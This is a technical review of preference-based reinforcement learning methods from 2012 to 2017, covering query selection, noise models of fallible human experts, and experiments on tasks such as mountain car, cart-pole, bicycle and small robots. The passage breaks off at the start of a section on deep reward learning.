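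A final example, from Freund and colleagues, applies to both mutual information and Expected Belief Change. Each input consists of a label, 1 or 2, and a number between 0 and 1, and the unknown rule has a separate threshold for each label. A question that halves the uncertainty about either threshold gives one bit of information, so a greedy program may choose either. If it spends ten questions on the first threshold, its error falls from 33% to 17%, and more questions about that threshold would barely help. If it alternates, the error falls to 1%. A mountain-car program could similarly keep refining its beliefs about the left-hand slope and neglect the right. The random start states make this less likely, because every candidate query begins somewhere new, but the selection rule still picks the highest-scoring query regardless of how often the car will visit its start state.

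## 2012: the tests on four simulated control tasks

Wilson and colleagues do not prove how fast either selection rule learns, so the evidence for their method comes from four experiments. Each uses a standard reinforcement learning problem in which a program has to move or balance something in simulation. A second program takes the expert's place and answers queries according to a known target policy, so the experimenters can compare the learned policy with the target.

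### The tasks

The acrobot is a two-link robot that hangs by its "hands" from a fixed point and has a motor only at the hip. The policy chooses positive, negative or zero torque, and its features are the two joint angles and their velocities. The target policy swings the robot up into a balanced handstand. At every step, the robot receives a penalty proportional to the distance between its foot and the foot's target position.

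The mountain car has the two actions and eight polynomial features described earlier, and it loses reward for every step it takes to reach the goal.

In cart-pole, a cart must keep a pole upright by moving back and forth. An episode ends when the pole falls or the cart leaves its track, and straying from the midpoint also reduces the reward. Wilson and colleagues list the features as the cart's velocity, the change in that velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. If the list is right, the policy has no information about the cart's position, although the return depends on it. The first two items may be a mistake for position and velocity.

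In the bicycle task, the policy has to keep a bicycle upright for 30,000 steps. It receives a penalty proportional to the bicycle's lean at every step, plus a fixed penalty for falling. The simulator dates from 1998, and the five actions and twenty features come from an earlier study of the same problem.

| Task | Actions × features | Parameters | Weight differences the answers can determine | Clip length (steps) |
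|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 3 × 4 | 12 | 8 | 10 |
| Mountain car | 2 × 8 | 16 | 8 | 10 |
| Cart-pole | 3 × 4 | 12 | 8 | 10 or 20 |
| Bicycle | 5 × 20 | 100 | 80 | 300 |

The fourth column follows from the softmax formula, in which only the differences between the actions' weights affect behaviour. By that count the three smaller tasks are the same size. (The description of cart-pole mentions only positive and negative changes of velocity, but 12 parameters and four features imply three actions.)

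### The procedure

Wilson and colleagues designed a near-optimal target policy for each task by hand. The simulated expert compares each pair of clips with that policy and draws its answer at random, with probabilities given by the probit model. The expert and the learner use the same distance and the same noise variance (σ_r² = 1). The learner's prior variance is 2.

The experimenters run the MAP policy (the sampled policy with the highest posterior density) on the task and plot its average return against the number of queries. Each graph has curves for Query by Disagreement, Expected Belief Change and the random baseline, which uses the same start-state distribution but draws its policies from the prior.

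The paper's text and its figure caption differ on two details. Each curve averages 20 learning runs according to the text, but 50 according to the caption. The uncertainty in a 20-run average is about 1.6 times that in a 50-run average, which matters where the curves are close together, and Wilson and colleagues report no significance test. The cart-pole clips are 10 steps long according to the text, but 20 according to the caption. Under the model's distance measure, a steady difference between two clips counts twice as much over 20 steps as over 10, so the simulated expert would make fewer mistakes with the longer clips.

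Picking the sampled policy with the highest posterior density adds noise. In the bicycle task, 20 directions in parameter space have no effect on behaviour, but the prior density still varies along them. For this reason alone, two sampled policies that behave identically will differ in density by a factor of 20 or more about half the time. By comparison, four answers can shift the odds by at most a factor of 16 between a policy that predicts them with certainty and one that guesses at random. With a few dozen answers, the choice of MAP policy therefore depends partly on luck. Wilson and colleagues mention averaging over the posterior, which would avoid this, but they don't test it.

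### What they found

The learner reached the target policy's performance in all four tasks, whichever way it chose its queries. Wilson and colleagues take the success of the random baseline as evidence that the sampler works. This is reasonable, because a badly broken sampler would have failed with any queries.

The benefit of choosing queries instead of asking them at random varied widely by task. In mountain car, the random baseline needed more than 500 queries to match what Expected Belief Change achieved with 50. Choosing queries also clearly helped in cart-pole, though the text gives no number. In acrobot, the random baseline found the target in 25 queries, which left little to improve. In the bicycle task, the three methods' curves were hard to tell apart.

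Expected Belief Change did slightly better than Query by Disagreement in every task except the bicycle, but it took ten times the computation. Whether the improvement justifies the extra computing time depends on how hard it is to get answers to the queries, and the paper gives no absolute times.

Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014) supply two of the missing numbers in *Programming by Feedback*, based on their reading of the graphs. They estimate that the 2012 method needed about 15 queries to keep the cart-pole balanced for more than 1,400 steps, and about 20 queries for the bicycle. They don't say which curves they read, though the choice makes little difference for the bicycle.

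The baseline makes it hard to say why selection helped. Query by Disagreement differs from it in two ways, because it draws policies from the posterior instead of the prior and rejects pairs that behave too much alike. The rejection test does very little in these tasks, since almost any two random policies pass it. Most of the gain in the mountain car may therefore come from choosing policies that fit the expert's earlier answers. A third baseline that drew two policies from the posterior and showed them without any test would have checked this with almost no extra work. The small advantage of Expected Belief Change over Query by Disagreement also suggests that the posterior draws account for most of the gain, because the two rules share those draws and differ only in how they select from them.

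Query selection often gives disappointing results in other settings too. Wilson and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of query-selection methods for logistic regression, a standard statistical classifier. Committee methods and methods that ask about the most uncertain item had mixed results against random choice. Methods from the theory of experimental design matched or beat random choice most often, but they were slow. Christiano and colleagues chose clips by how much several learned reward models disagreed about them, and performance on some tasks improved when they replaced this rule with random choice.

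### Plateaus

Wilson and colleagues looked at the clips to find out why the random baseline did so badly on the mountain car and cart-pole. Its pairs tended to be hard to tell apart, and its later queries tended to resemble earlier ones. They attribute this to "plateaus", regions of parameter space where different parameters produce almost the same behaviour.

The mountain car shows how large such a region can be. Take unscaled features in Gymnasium's units, with a car at x = −0.5 and a policy drawn from the 2012 prior. If the car rolls right at 0.02 instead of left, the policy's chance of pushing right typically changes by about two percentage points or less. Nearly all of the prior therefore consists of policies that ignore which way the car is rolling, and a policy has to respond to that to rock its way out of the valley. The random baseline keeps drawing from this region, so the expert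 sees cars with slightly different habits of pushing left or right, over and over. The two selection rules escape because the answers shift the posterior towards policies that do react to velocity, and the next clips come from those. (Rescaling the velocity features would shrink the plateau, so its size in the actual experiment is unknown.)

Fifty answers can provide at most 50 bits of information. If the random baseline needed more than 500 queries to collect the same information, then by this rough calculation each of its queries provided less than 0.1 bits on average. In the bicycle task, by contrast, a random query must have been nearly as informative as a selected one.

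The explanation for the plateau is plausible, but the only evidence for it comes from inspecting the queries, not measuring them. Plotting the average distance between the clips in each pair for all three methods would have shown directly whether the random pairs were harder to tell apart.

### The start states

Wilson and colleagues think random queries did so well on the bicycle for different reasons, namely the choice of start states and the 300-step clips. In most configurations, the bicycle is already falling into a spiral from which no policy can save it. Steering then hardly changes what happens, so two policies produce nearly the same clip and the learner gains nothing from the expert's answer. To avoid such states, they drew every start state from close to balance, where bad policies soon become easy to spot and good ones are not rare.

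This choice builds in knowledge that the method is supposed to get from the expert. To write a start-state distribution near balance, someone has to know what a balanced bicycle looks like and roughly how far it can lean and still recover. Akrour and colleagues argue more generally that the 2012 method assumes considerable expertise about the problem, through a prior over which initial states are interesting. Their own method shows long demonstrations, so the designer doesn't have to pick out the interesting moments.

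The random baseline benefits from the same knowledge, because in the bicycle task it picks at random from states that a designer has already selected. The result therefore doesn't show that choosing queries is useless on hard tasks. A test with uniform start states would have shown how much of this selection the two rules could do themselves. Query by Disagreement is at least meant to skip states where the candidate policies behave alike, as they do in an unrecoverable spiral. However, its threshold rejects very little over 300 steps, so it might not have skipped them.

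Wilson and colleagues don't describe the start-state distributions for the other three tasks, but sampling each of their two or four variables uniformly within bounds would probably be enough. The approach gets harder as the state grows. Christiano and colleagues point out that in high-dimensional tasks, random states will not be reachable, and the intended behaviour occupies only a small part of the space. For example, a screen of random pixels will never appear in an Atari game. Christiano and colleagues also don't assume that the program can reset the system to any state, so their two clips usually begin in different states, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

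### An expert built from the learner's own model

Because the simulated expert answers according to the same response model that the learner uses, the experiments test the sampler and the selection rules but not the model of the expert. Christiano and colleagues raise this objection, calling the feedback "synthetic", and doubt whether the method would work with real human feedback or extend to complex tasks. Their own paper mentions cart-pole only for comparison, as an example of how difficult the tasks in earlier work typically were.

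The noise level is fixed throughout, and the learner knows it. It is also low for these tasks, since in the earlier mountain-car example the expert was right 97% of the time about two clips that differed in a single action. The simulated expert makes frequent mistakes only when the clips are almost equally good, and then a mistake matters little. The experiments therefore barely test the probit model's main purpose, which is coping with an expert who errs. Wilson and colleagues don't report how often the expert chose the worse clip.

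Raising σ_r to 4 would have lowered the accuracy on that comparison to just under 70%. It would also have allowed a more revealing test, in which the expert's error rate differs from the rate set in the learner's model. Two years later, Akrour and colleagues ran this kind of test on their own method, varying both the noise of a simulated user and the noise level set in the program's model of that user.

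The simulated expert also detects differences that a person would miss. In the earlier pair of mountain-car clips, the cars push in opposite directions for ten steps. The expert places these clips about 20 noise units apart because it compares the pushes themselves. But the cars end up only about 0.1 apart on a track 1.8 long, and each clip would last a third of a second at 30 frames a second. A person would see two cars barely moving unless the display also showed which way each engine was pushing.

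Christiano and colleagues ran their own method with both human and synthetic answers, which gives some idea of how much real people would have changed the 2012 results. On all but one of their simulated robotics tasks, human answers were between half as efficient as synthetic ones and equally efficient. On the remaining task they did better, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer a robot that was standing upright. On Atari games, human answers often did about as well as a set of synthetic answers 40% smaller. In one game, Qbert, the program never got past the first level with human answers, possibly because short clips of it are confusing. Each result with people comes from a single run. The 2012 method would probably suffer more from a mismatch with people's preferences, because it relies on a specific formula for distance from a target policy, while Christiano and colleagues'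 method fits a flexible reward model to whatever people prefer.

The learner also has a perfect simulator for both the clips and the candidate policies' runs. On a real robot, the clips would come from the machine and the candidate runs from an imperfect model of it. Even the true target policy's simulated runs would then differ from its own clips, because the model leaves out friction or delays. Part of that error would be common to both clips and cancel in the margin, but the tests can't show how much would remain.

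### Short clips or whole attempts

Wilson and colleagues argue that pairs of short clips are intuitive and manageable for an expert, who judges snippets instead of whole solutions. Even the bicycle clips, at 300 steps, show only a few seconds of riding because that simulator uses a fine time scale. The full bicycle task is a hundred times longer than a clip.

Akrour and colleagues accept that short clips lighten the expert's work and that long demonstrations make ranking errors more likely. But they say their method needs only two answers for cart-pole, against about 15 for the 2012 method, and 15 for the bicycle, against about 20. These counts are not directly comparable. In cart-pole, their simulated user judges demonstrations of up to 3,000 steps, and two answers involve three demonstrations, or up to 9,000 steps. Fifteen of the 2012 queries contain at most 600 steps in total. Their cart-pole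 also has a smaller state, with two variables instead of four. The 2012 method may well take less of the expert's time.

But short clips require more judgment from the expert. Akrour and colleagues list the ability to compare parts of a behaviour among the assumptions of the 2012 method. In the mountain car task, the right move is often to back away from the flag. Anybody can see that a whole attempt reached the flag, but a person would have to know that backing up helps in order to prefer a clip that shows it. The simulated expert has this knowledge built in, because it has the target policy. The experiments therefore cover only experts who understand the strategy as well as the goal, even though one reason for asking for comparisons was that people can recognise good behaviour without knowing how to produce it.

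Christiano and colleagues collected some evidence on clip length from real raters. Their program learned much more per clip from longer clips, but much less per frame. Very short clips were inefficient because raters needed a while to understand the situation. Beyond that point, judging time grew roughly in proportion to clip length. They chose clips of one to two seconds, the shortest length at which this held, and raters took three to five seconds to answer. By that standard, the 2012 bicycle clips are about the right length, and the ten-step clips in the other tasks are probably too short for a person to judge efficiently.

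### What the theory predicts, and what the graphs measure

Wilson and colleagues introduce Query by Disagreement as a relative of query by committee, so the theory of query by committee can be used to estimate how many answers the four tasks would need. Freund and colleagues analyse problems in which an unknown rule has d adjustable numbers and the error is the chance of predicting an answer wrongly. Ignoring constant factors, reaching an error of ε takes about d/ε answers if the questions are random and about d·log₂(1/ε) if a committee chooses them. The table applies these formulas to the four tasks for an error of 5%, taking d to be the number of weight differences. Akrour and colleagues read the measured figures for cart-pole and the bicycle from the graphs.

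| Task | d | Predicted, random | Predicted, selected | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 8 | 160 | 35 | 25 random, slightly fewer selected |
| Mountain car | 8 | 160 | 35 | over 500 random to match 50 selected |
| Cart-pole | 8 | 160 | 35 | about 15, with selection clearly better than random |
| Bicycle | 80 | 1,600 | 350 | about 20 with any method |

The predictions are only orders of magnitude, and trajectory queries break several of the theorem's conditions, but the predicted pattern is still wrong. The theory predicts the same proportional saving for all four tasks, a factor of about five, and by far the largest absolute saving for the bicycle. The experiments found a saving of more than a factor of ten in one of the three equal-sized tasks, almost no saving in another, and no detectable saving for the bicycle. Only the mountain car result roughly matches the theory.

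In the bicycle task, the learner must have found a policy that balances well without determining most of the target policy's parameters. Twenty answers provide at most 20 bits, and learning just the signs of 80 unrelated weight differences would take 80 bits. Finding a policy that balances well is possible with so few answers if good policies are common. If one in a thousand policies drawn from the prior can ride the bicycle, ten perfectly reliable answers could in principle be enough to find one.

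The theory concerns mispredicted answers, while the graphs show return. When many policies do a task equally well, the return levels off long before the learner can predict the expert's answers. The bicycle curves therefore neither support nor contradict the theory.

The bounds on greedy selection don't help here either, because they don't cover random queries.

Wilson and colleagues could have tested the learner more directly, because they wrote the target policies themselves. They could have drawn a few hundred new queries from a fixed set of start states and policies, and counted how often the learner correctly predicted the simulated expert's preference after 10, 20 or 50 answers. Plotting the results for all three methods would have shown whether query selection made the error fall exponentially. It would also have shown whether the bicycle learner had learned the expert's preferences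 or had only found one of many ways to stay upright.

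## 2013 to 2016: modelling an expert who makes mistakes

People answer least reliably at the beginning of a learning run, when every behaviour the program shows is poor and may seem equally useless, and at the end, when all are good and the remaining differences are easy to misjudge. Akrour and colleagues started from this problem in their 2014 paper, *Programming by Feedback*. They add that a user who sees no progress may become discouraged and answer less consistently, which slows the program further.

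In 2012, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag published a method that assumed the expert always answered correctly. In 2013 they reported, in *On-board Robot Interactive Training*, that this assumption hardly held when a person judged a physical robot.

The 2012 probit model allows for an expert who guesses when two clips are equally good, but it can predict a reliable answer when both look equally bad and a real person might choose at random. Its margin measures distance from a target policy, which can differ a lot between such clips, for example two in which the bicycle falls. The designer also has to fix the model's noise level before seeing any answers.

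### The ridge model

*Programming by Feedback* describes each trajectory with a list of numbers y, such as the discounted time spent in each state. It models the user's utility as a weighted sum, w·y, where the weight vector w is unknown and has length 1. The program starts with a uniform distribution over all such vectors and updates it after each answer. This distribution represents uncertainty about what the user values, whereas the one used by Wilson and colleagues represents uncertainty about the policy the expert has in mind.

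The preference margin between two trajectories is z = w·(y − y′). The ridge model assumes that the user never errs when the margin exceeds some threshold δ, and that the chance of an error changes linearly inside it:

P(first preferred | z, δ) = 1 if z > δ, 0 if z < −δ, and (δ + z)/(2δ) otherwise

With δ = 1, a user picks the better trajectory 75% of the time when the margin is 0.5 and always when it is above 1. A less competent user has a larger δ.

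Nobody knows δ, so Akrour and colleagues assume that it is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and a maximum M, and average over it. For a margin between 0 and M, values of δ below z make the answer certain, and values above z give the linear formula:

P = (1/M) · [ ∫₀^z 1 dδ + ∫_z^M (1/2 + z/(2δ)) dδ ]

= (1/M) · [ z + (M − z)/2 + (z/2)·log(M/z) ]

= 1/2 + (z/2M)·(1 + log(M/z))

The logarithm is natural, and using |z| inside it makes the formula work for negative margins too. Beyond M in either direction, the probability is exactly 1 or 0. The user picks the better trajectory 67% of the time when the margin is a tenth of M, 80% at a quarter of M, and 92% at half of M.

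*Interactive Robot Education*, another 2013 paper, by Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, points out that the averaged curve looks much like the probit. However, the averaged curve has an infinite slope at zero, because the average includes users with a δ close to 0, who notice even tiny differences. It also reaches certainty at M, whereas the probit only approaches it.

The averaging treats δ as a fresh draw for every answer. Akrour and colleagues rejected the alternative, a single hidden δ for the whole run, because one bad mistake would affect later predictions. Let M be 1, and suppose the user errs at a margin of 0.9. With a single δ, this is possible under the true weights only if δ is at least 0.9. The true weights then give a correct later answer at a margin of 0.45 a probability of at most 75%, even if the user never errs again, and false weights that happen to fit every answer become more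 probable. With a fresh δ each time, the mistake has no effect on later predictions, and the true weights still give that answer 90%. Akrour and colleagues accept that a fresh δ may slow learning when the user is consistent, but it copes with users who change their minds and with several people taking turns.

The update also takes little compute. The margin is a sum of products, so evaluating each candidate w takes a few multiplications per answer, while the 2012 method needs many simulated runs. However, turning a sampled w into a policy takes a round of reinforcement learning, which the 2012 method avoids.

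### Choosing questions as if the answers were correct

The program chooses questions by the utility-of-selection criteria of Viappiani and Boutilier, which score a pair of trajectories either as a shortlist or as a question. When the user answers without error, the best shortlist is also a best question, and it is much easier to find. Akrour and colleagues worked out how much is lost by using the best shortlist as the question when the user's errors follow the ridge model.

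If the user picks the worse of two trajectories, the loss is the margin between them. The expected loss from errors is therefore the margin times the chance of an error:

z·(1 − P) = (z/2)·[1 − (z/M)·(1 + log(M/z))]

The loss is small when z is small, because little is at stake, and when z is near M, because errors are rare. It peaks at about 0.051·M, or M/19.6, when z is about 0.285·M and the user errs 18% of the time.

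Errors can't make any question more valuable, so the best question for a fallible user is worth no more than the best shortlist for a perfect one. Errors reduce the value of that shortlist by at most M/19.6, and using a pair as a question is always at least as valuable as using it as a shortlist. A program that ignores errors when choosing its question, but accounts for them when updating its beliefs, therefore chooses a question whose value is within M/19.6 of the best available.

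In the robot trials M was 1/2, so the loss was at most 0.025, on a scale where two trajectories can differ by up to 1.41. That is small at the start of a run. But the bound is absolute, so it is little help near the end, when the best question may offer an improvement of only 0.01 and a useless question would also satisfy the bound.

The program doesn't quite reach the best shortlist either. It always pairs a new trajectory with the best one so far, which halves what the user has to watch. Its iterative search for the new trajectory may stop at a local optimum, so it restarts from different sampled weights to improve the result.

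### One wrong answer under three models

The probit and logit models measure the margin in units of their noise scale, and the ridge model in units of utility, so a comparison depends on M. The table gives the probability of a wrong answer under each model, with M set to 4 and to 8. (The logit column uses the plain logistic curve, without the rescaling by 1.7 that brings it close to the probit.)

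| Margin | Probit | Logit | Ridge, M = 4 | Ridge, M = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.159 | 0.269 | 0.202 | 0.308 |
| 2 | 0.023 | 0.119 | 0.077 | 0.202 |
| 4 | 0.00003 | 0.018 | 0 | 0.077 |
| 8 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.0003 | 0 | 0 |

These probabilities determine how much one mistake distorts the posterior. Suppose the expert presses the wrong button at a margin of 4, and a rival set of parameters gives every answer a probability of one half. Under the probit, the mistake divides the weight of the true parameters relative to the rival by about 16,000. Each later correct answer can at most double that relative weight, so the true parameters need at least 14 correct answers to recover. They need at least five under the logit and about three under the ridge model with M = 8.

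With M = 4, the wrong answer has probability zero under the true weights, so their posterior probability stays at zero whatever the user says afterwards, as in the halving methods that eliminate every contradicted hypothesis. How forgiving the ridge model is therefore depends on M. With M = 8 it is the most forgiving of the three at margins of 1, 2 and 4, and with M = 4 it falls between the probit and the logit at margins of 1 and 2. At margins of M or more it is always the harshest. Akrour and colleagues see it as an advantage that M has a plain meaning, the utility difference beyond which nobody errs. But a designer who sets M too low loses the protection against mistakes that a noise model is supposed to provide.

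Psychologists who fit such curves to people's judgments often add a lapse rate, a small chance that the person answers at random whatever the margin. With a lapse rate of 2%, every answer would have a probability of at least 1% under all three models, and six correct answers would make up for one slip at any margin. None of the papers from this period included a lapse rate. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin, Hong and colleagues, 2024) takes a related approach, treating wrong labels as sparse outliers.

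### Mistakes with a common cause

The logit and ridge models share the 2012 model's assumption that errors are independent. Bukharin and colleagues list personal bias, ambiguous context and lack of training as reasons for wrong labels, and each can affect many answers in the same way.

Suppose an expert misunderstands one feature of a task and gets five comparisons wrong because of it, each at a margin of 2. Relative to a rival hypothesis that treats every answer as a coin toss, the likelihood of the true parameters falls by a factor of about 5 million under the probit, 1,300 under the logit and 94 under the ridge model with M = 8. If the five answers really come from one misunderstanding, they should count roughly as one error, which would reduce the likelihood by a factor of only 22, 4 or 2.5, respectively. A softer curve reduces the penalty but still counts the answers as independent errors.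 If the misunderstanding persists, the program will put more probability on the wrong parameters as it receives more answers.

Comparing each new trajectory with the best so far also links the user's errors. If the user wrongly prefers a poor trajectory, it becomes the reference for the next question. The user also compares each new trajectory with a memory of the best one, so a distorted memory can affect several answers in a row.

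Errors on close comparisons remain an open problem. Driss, Davey and Akrour (2026), in *PB²*, find that existing methods still perform substantially worse when evaluators make mistakes on similar trajectories. To address this, they maintain a varied population of policies so that the program can show clips that are easy to tell apart.

### When the program distrusts its user

*Programming by Feedback* mainly tests the ridge model on a simulated grid of 25 squares. The agent can stay put or move in four directions, and half of its moves fail. The hidden utility is highest at the goal and falls off with distance, so many squares are worth almost the same. The simulated user errs according to the ridge model with a maximum of M_E, while the program assumes a maximum of M_A. Each maximum is set to 0.25, 0.5 or 1, and the results are averaged over 21 runs.

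The program's learning speed depended most on the user's real competence. A program that greatly underestimated a good user (M_E = 0.25, M_A = 1) still learned faster than one that accurately estimated a mediocre user (M_E = M_A = 0.5).

Surprisingly, users made more mistakes when the program was set to treat them as less reliable. With M_E held at 0.25, the user's error rate was higher when M_A was 1 than when it was 0.25. The simulated user was identical in both cases, so the difference came from the questions. With M_A = 0.25, an answer eliminates all weights that contradict it by a margin of 0.25. With M_A = 1, the same answer only shifts the odds against those weights by about 4 to 1. The program therefore learns more slowly and keeps showing poor trajectories, which are hard to rank, so the user makes more mistakes.

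This result covers only one of the two kinds of mismatch, because M_A was never smaller than M_E. A program that trusts its user too much would sometimes eliminate the true weights, which is the ridge model's worst failure, and the experiment could not measure how often that happens. The poster by Akrour and colleagues sensibly advises trusting the expert to a limited extent, but the tests support only the warning against trusting the expert too little.

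The program needed about 30 answers to reach the target behaviour. Akrour and colleagues attribute the slow progress to describing a trajectory only by the time it spends in each square, which leaves out which squares are neighbours.

An earlier version, described in *On-board Robot Interactive Training*, did worse, with only 75% of 41 runs having reached the goal after 60 answers. Akrour and colleagues attribute this mainly to representing the posterior by a fixed set of sampled weights, most of which became irrelevant as answers came in. The later version drew new samples by Markov chain Monte Carlo whenever too few of the old ones were still relevant. The simulated user also changed, from one who rewarded reaching the goal early to one who rewarded staying there, so the improvement can't be credited to the sampler alone.

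### Cart-pole and bicycle

On cart-pole, the program needed two answers on average over 48 runs, whatever the values of M_E and M_A, so the task is a poor test of a noise model. The program described each trajectory by nine numbers, each measuring the time spent near one combination of the pole's angle and angular velocity. One of these combinations was the balanced position, and the program mostly needed the answers to identify it. The program also started with 33,000 recorded transitions, so it could work out a policy for any candidate weights without new trials.

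In the bicycle task, the policy was a neural network with 210 weights and continuous actions. The 21 runs averaged 15 answers each, with M_E and M_A both set to 1. Akrour and colleagues write that performance degrades gracefully as noise increases, but their graph shows only this setting. Controllers tended either to fall within 300 steps or to ride to the end, so the better one was obvious in any comparison between the two kinds.

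Both counts are lower than their estimates for the 2012 method, though the set-ups differ and they never ran that method. They attribute the bicycle result to the program learning a utility over trajectories, while the 2012 method learns policy parameters and so has about five times as many unknowns. This is plausible, since a policy needs weights for each of five actions and a utility function doesn't. But the 2012 learner succeeded without determining most of its unknowns, so the number of unknowns alone doesn't predict how many answers a method needs.

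### Two robots

The only evidence about real errors comes from a small wheeled robot called the e-puck. In the two 2013 papers, it had to drive up to a second, stationary robot with its lights on. The program reduced the camera image to 16 states, one for each combination of five distances and three directions, plus one for when nothing was in sight. The robot could stay still, go forwards or backwards, or turn either way. After each demonstration of 80 time steps, the expert touched the front sensors if it was better than the best so far or the back sensors if it was worse, then put the robot back at the start.

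Akrour and colleagues also let the expert give a third answer, by touching the side sensors, when neither trajectory was better. The program recorded this as two contradictory answers, one preferring each trajectory. Their joint probability is P·(1 − P), which is 0.25 at zero margin, 0.07 at half of M and 0 at M, so the answer favours weights that give the two trajectories equal value. The expert can therefore answer truthfully at the start of a run, when all the trajectories look equally bad.

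The authors acted as the experts. In all five runs the robot reached the goal state after five answers. In one run the expert made a mistake at the third answer, preferring a trajectory that spent much less time at the goal. The weight for having nothing in sight then rose above all the others, and the robot's next policy went wrong. The robot recovered after one more answer.

The two papers also attribute a fall in average performance to this mistake. *On-board Robot Interactive Training* places the fall at the sixth step, which is hard to reconcile with an error at the third answer and a recovery at the fourth, unless the numbering differs. The evidence that the ridge model can recover from a real error comes from one case in an easy task. No run used a probit or an error-free model on the same answers, so the trials don't show whether the ridge model was responsible for the recovery.

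The Nao, a humanoid robot 58 cm tall, had to reach a given posture, such as a raised hand. It had three actions and ten steps per demonstration, and the program estimated the effects of its actions from 1,000 random trials. Over five runs, the program needed an average of 10 answers with 13 states and 24 with 20 states. With 20 states, the shortest route to the target took ten actions, so a demonstration could reach it only if every action was right. Akrour and colleagues conclude that people can teach a robot simple behaviours in minutes, but they report no error rate for the Nao.

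### Learning without a model of the world

These methods all required knowledge of how the world responds to actions. The 2012 method needed a simulator that could start in any state, and *Programming by Feedback* needed either a simulator or a large set of recorded transitions. *Model-Free Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann, 2016) removed this requirement by improving the policy gradually, using only trajectories that the learner produced.

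In each round, the learner first estimates a utility function from the answers so far. It then recalculates the utility of every transition it has ever recorded, and estimates from these Q(s, a), the long-run utility of taking action a in state s. Because a recorded transition already contains the world's response, the learner never has to predict one. Next, it shifts the policy towards better actions by weighting each recorded action by

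exp((Q(s, a) − V(s)) / η)

where V(s) is a baseline for the state. The number η controls how greedy the change is, and the learner sets it so that the new policy stays within a fixed statistical distance of the old one. This limit keeps the policy random enough to produce varied trajectories, which serve both for learning about the world and as material for questions. Finally, the learner produces ten new trajectories and asks the expert to compare the one with the highest estimated utility with the best so far.

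The utility estimate came in two forms. The first is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that can be solved quickly and exactly. It adds up the margins in favour of the expert's answers and counts negative margins double, so a contradicted answer lowers a utility function's total in proportion to the margin but never rules that function out.

The other form is Bayesian, with an unusual response model. After n answers, it gives each answer the probability

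((n − 1)/n)·[1 if the margin favours the answer, 0 if not] + (1/n)·1/(1 + exp(−m·d))

where d is the margin in favour of the answer and m sets the steepness of the logistic curve. After 20 answers, a wrong answer has a probability below 2.5% even when the two trajectories are almost equally good, where the probit, logit and ridge models all give about 50%. The model also becomes less tolerant as n grows. It therefore assumes the most reliable answers late in a run, when the comparisons are closest. The harm may be limited, because a small change in the weights is usually enough to satisfy a wrong answer on a close comparison.

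The experiments couldn't test this, because the simulated expert compared true total rewards and never erred. Wirth and colleagues left noisy answers for future work. They ran 20 trials per task, or 10 for the acrobot, and asked the expert two questions in the first round and one in each later round.

| Task | Rounds | Steps per trajectory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid of 25 squares | 25 | not given | the linear program did best, and the new method beat *Programming by Feedback* |
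| Bicycle | 25 | 50 | the linear program and the Bayesian average were nearly equal |
| Pendulum swing-up | 40 | 60 | the linear program reached a plateau first, and the most likely sampled weights eventually did best |
| Acrobot | 15 | 500 | the linear program reached a median return of −211, against −385 for an earlier method |

The grid result is the first direct comparison with *Programming by Feedback*, made on the same task and with Akrour's help. The bicycle task uses ten trajectories of 50 steps in each of 25 rounds, or 12,500 steps of experience. The 2012 sampler needs far more simulation than that for a single update.

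On the acrobot task, learning is hard to start even when the expert makes no mistakes. A random policy rarely reaches the goal within 500 steps, so most early trajectories tie and the expert has no preference between them. The experimenters therefore had to ensure that every run produced a preference within its first three rounds.

Each linear program took less than 0.1 seconds to solve, while the Bayesian sampler took between 80 and 150 seconds. Wirth and colleagues conclude that elaborate methods for choosing questions may be unnecessary if the policy stays random enough. The grid result can't prove this, because their method differs from *Programming by Feedback* in too many ways, but the conclusion is consistent with the 2012 bicycle result, where random questions did as well as selected ones. The tests also favoured the linear program because the answers contained no errors, which removes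 the main reason to keep track of uncertainty about w.

### The 2017 survey

The survey by Wirth and colleagues describes the 2012 method as one of two approaches that learn a policy directly, and the only one that keeps a distribution over policies. The other, by Busa-Fekete and colleagues, ranks candidate policies by asking the expert to compare their trajectories. It needs no distance function, but it takes many more answers because each answer applies only to the two policies that produced the trajectories. The 2012 method can use one answer to judge every candidate policy because it has a distance function, though the survey criticises that function as hard to define.

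According to the survey, the 2012 method requires a parametric policy and either a known model of the world or the ability to start in any state. Choosing the policy's form takes knowledge of the task, but good forms exist for many robotics problems and make learning easier by reducing the number of parameters. The survey also notes that direct searches over policy parameters typically work with fewer than a hundred of them, so the 100-parameter bicycle policy is at the edge of the usual range.

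Two further criticisms are that the method uses a single mechanism to explore both the world and the expert's preferences, and that it discards every trajectory it doesn't show to the expert. The method of Wirth and colleagues learns about the world from all its trajectories. The 2012 sampler needs no new runs on the real system, but it constantly runs candidate policies in the simulator, so the survey is only partly right to credit it with needing no new trajectories.

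Akrour and the three researchers who wrote the 2016 paper also wrote the survey, so they were judging a competitor to their own methods. They were equally critical of the whole field, which had no common set of tests. Papers that used the same task often changed the noise, the features or the limits on actions, so their results were usually not comparable. The typical figure of 5 to 40 answers per task came mostly from small simulated problems where a program derived the answers from a known reward. Wilson and colleagues' comparison of their own two rules was the only experiment the survey could cite on how to choose questions.

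When no good policy form is available, the survey recommends learning a utility for individual states and actions, because the designer can then use standard reinforcement learning algorithms to improve the policy.

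## 2017 to 2024: beliefs about rewards replace beliefs about policies

Christiano and colleagues took their query format from the 2012 paper when they scaled preference learning up to deep neural networks. A person watches two short clips of the program's behaviour and chooses the better one. But the researchers dropped the target policy and the posterior over its parameters. Instead, one network estimates the reward for each observation and action, and a second network, the policy, learns to maximise that estimate by ordinary reinforcement learning. Their tasks were Atari games and simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom. Nobody had written features for these tasks or could draw sensible start states for them at random.

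Roboticists also moved from learning policies to learning rewards, but they kept the Bayesian approach. Their reward functions had only a handful of unknown weights, and each user had time to answer dozens of queries, not thousands.

### Three networks in place of a posterior

In the 2017 method, the policy keeps practising while people answer queries about its recent behaviour and the reward network learns from their answers. The response model is the logit with one change:

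P(first preferred) = 0.05 + 0.9 / (1 + exp(−z))

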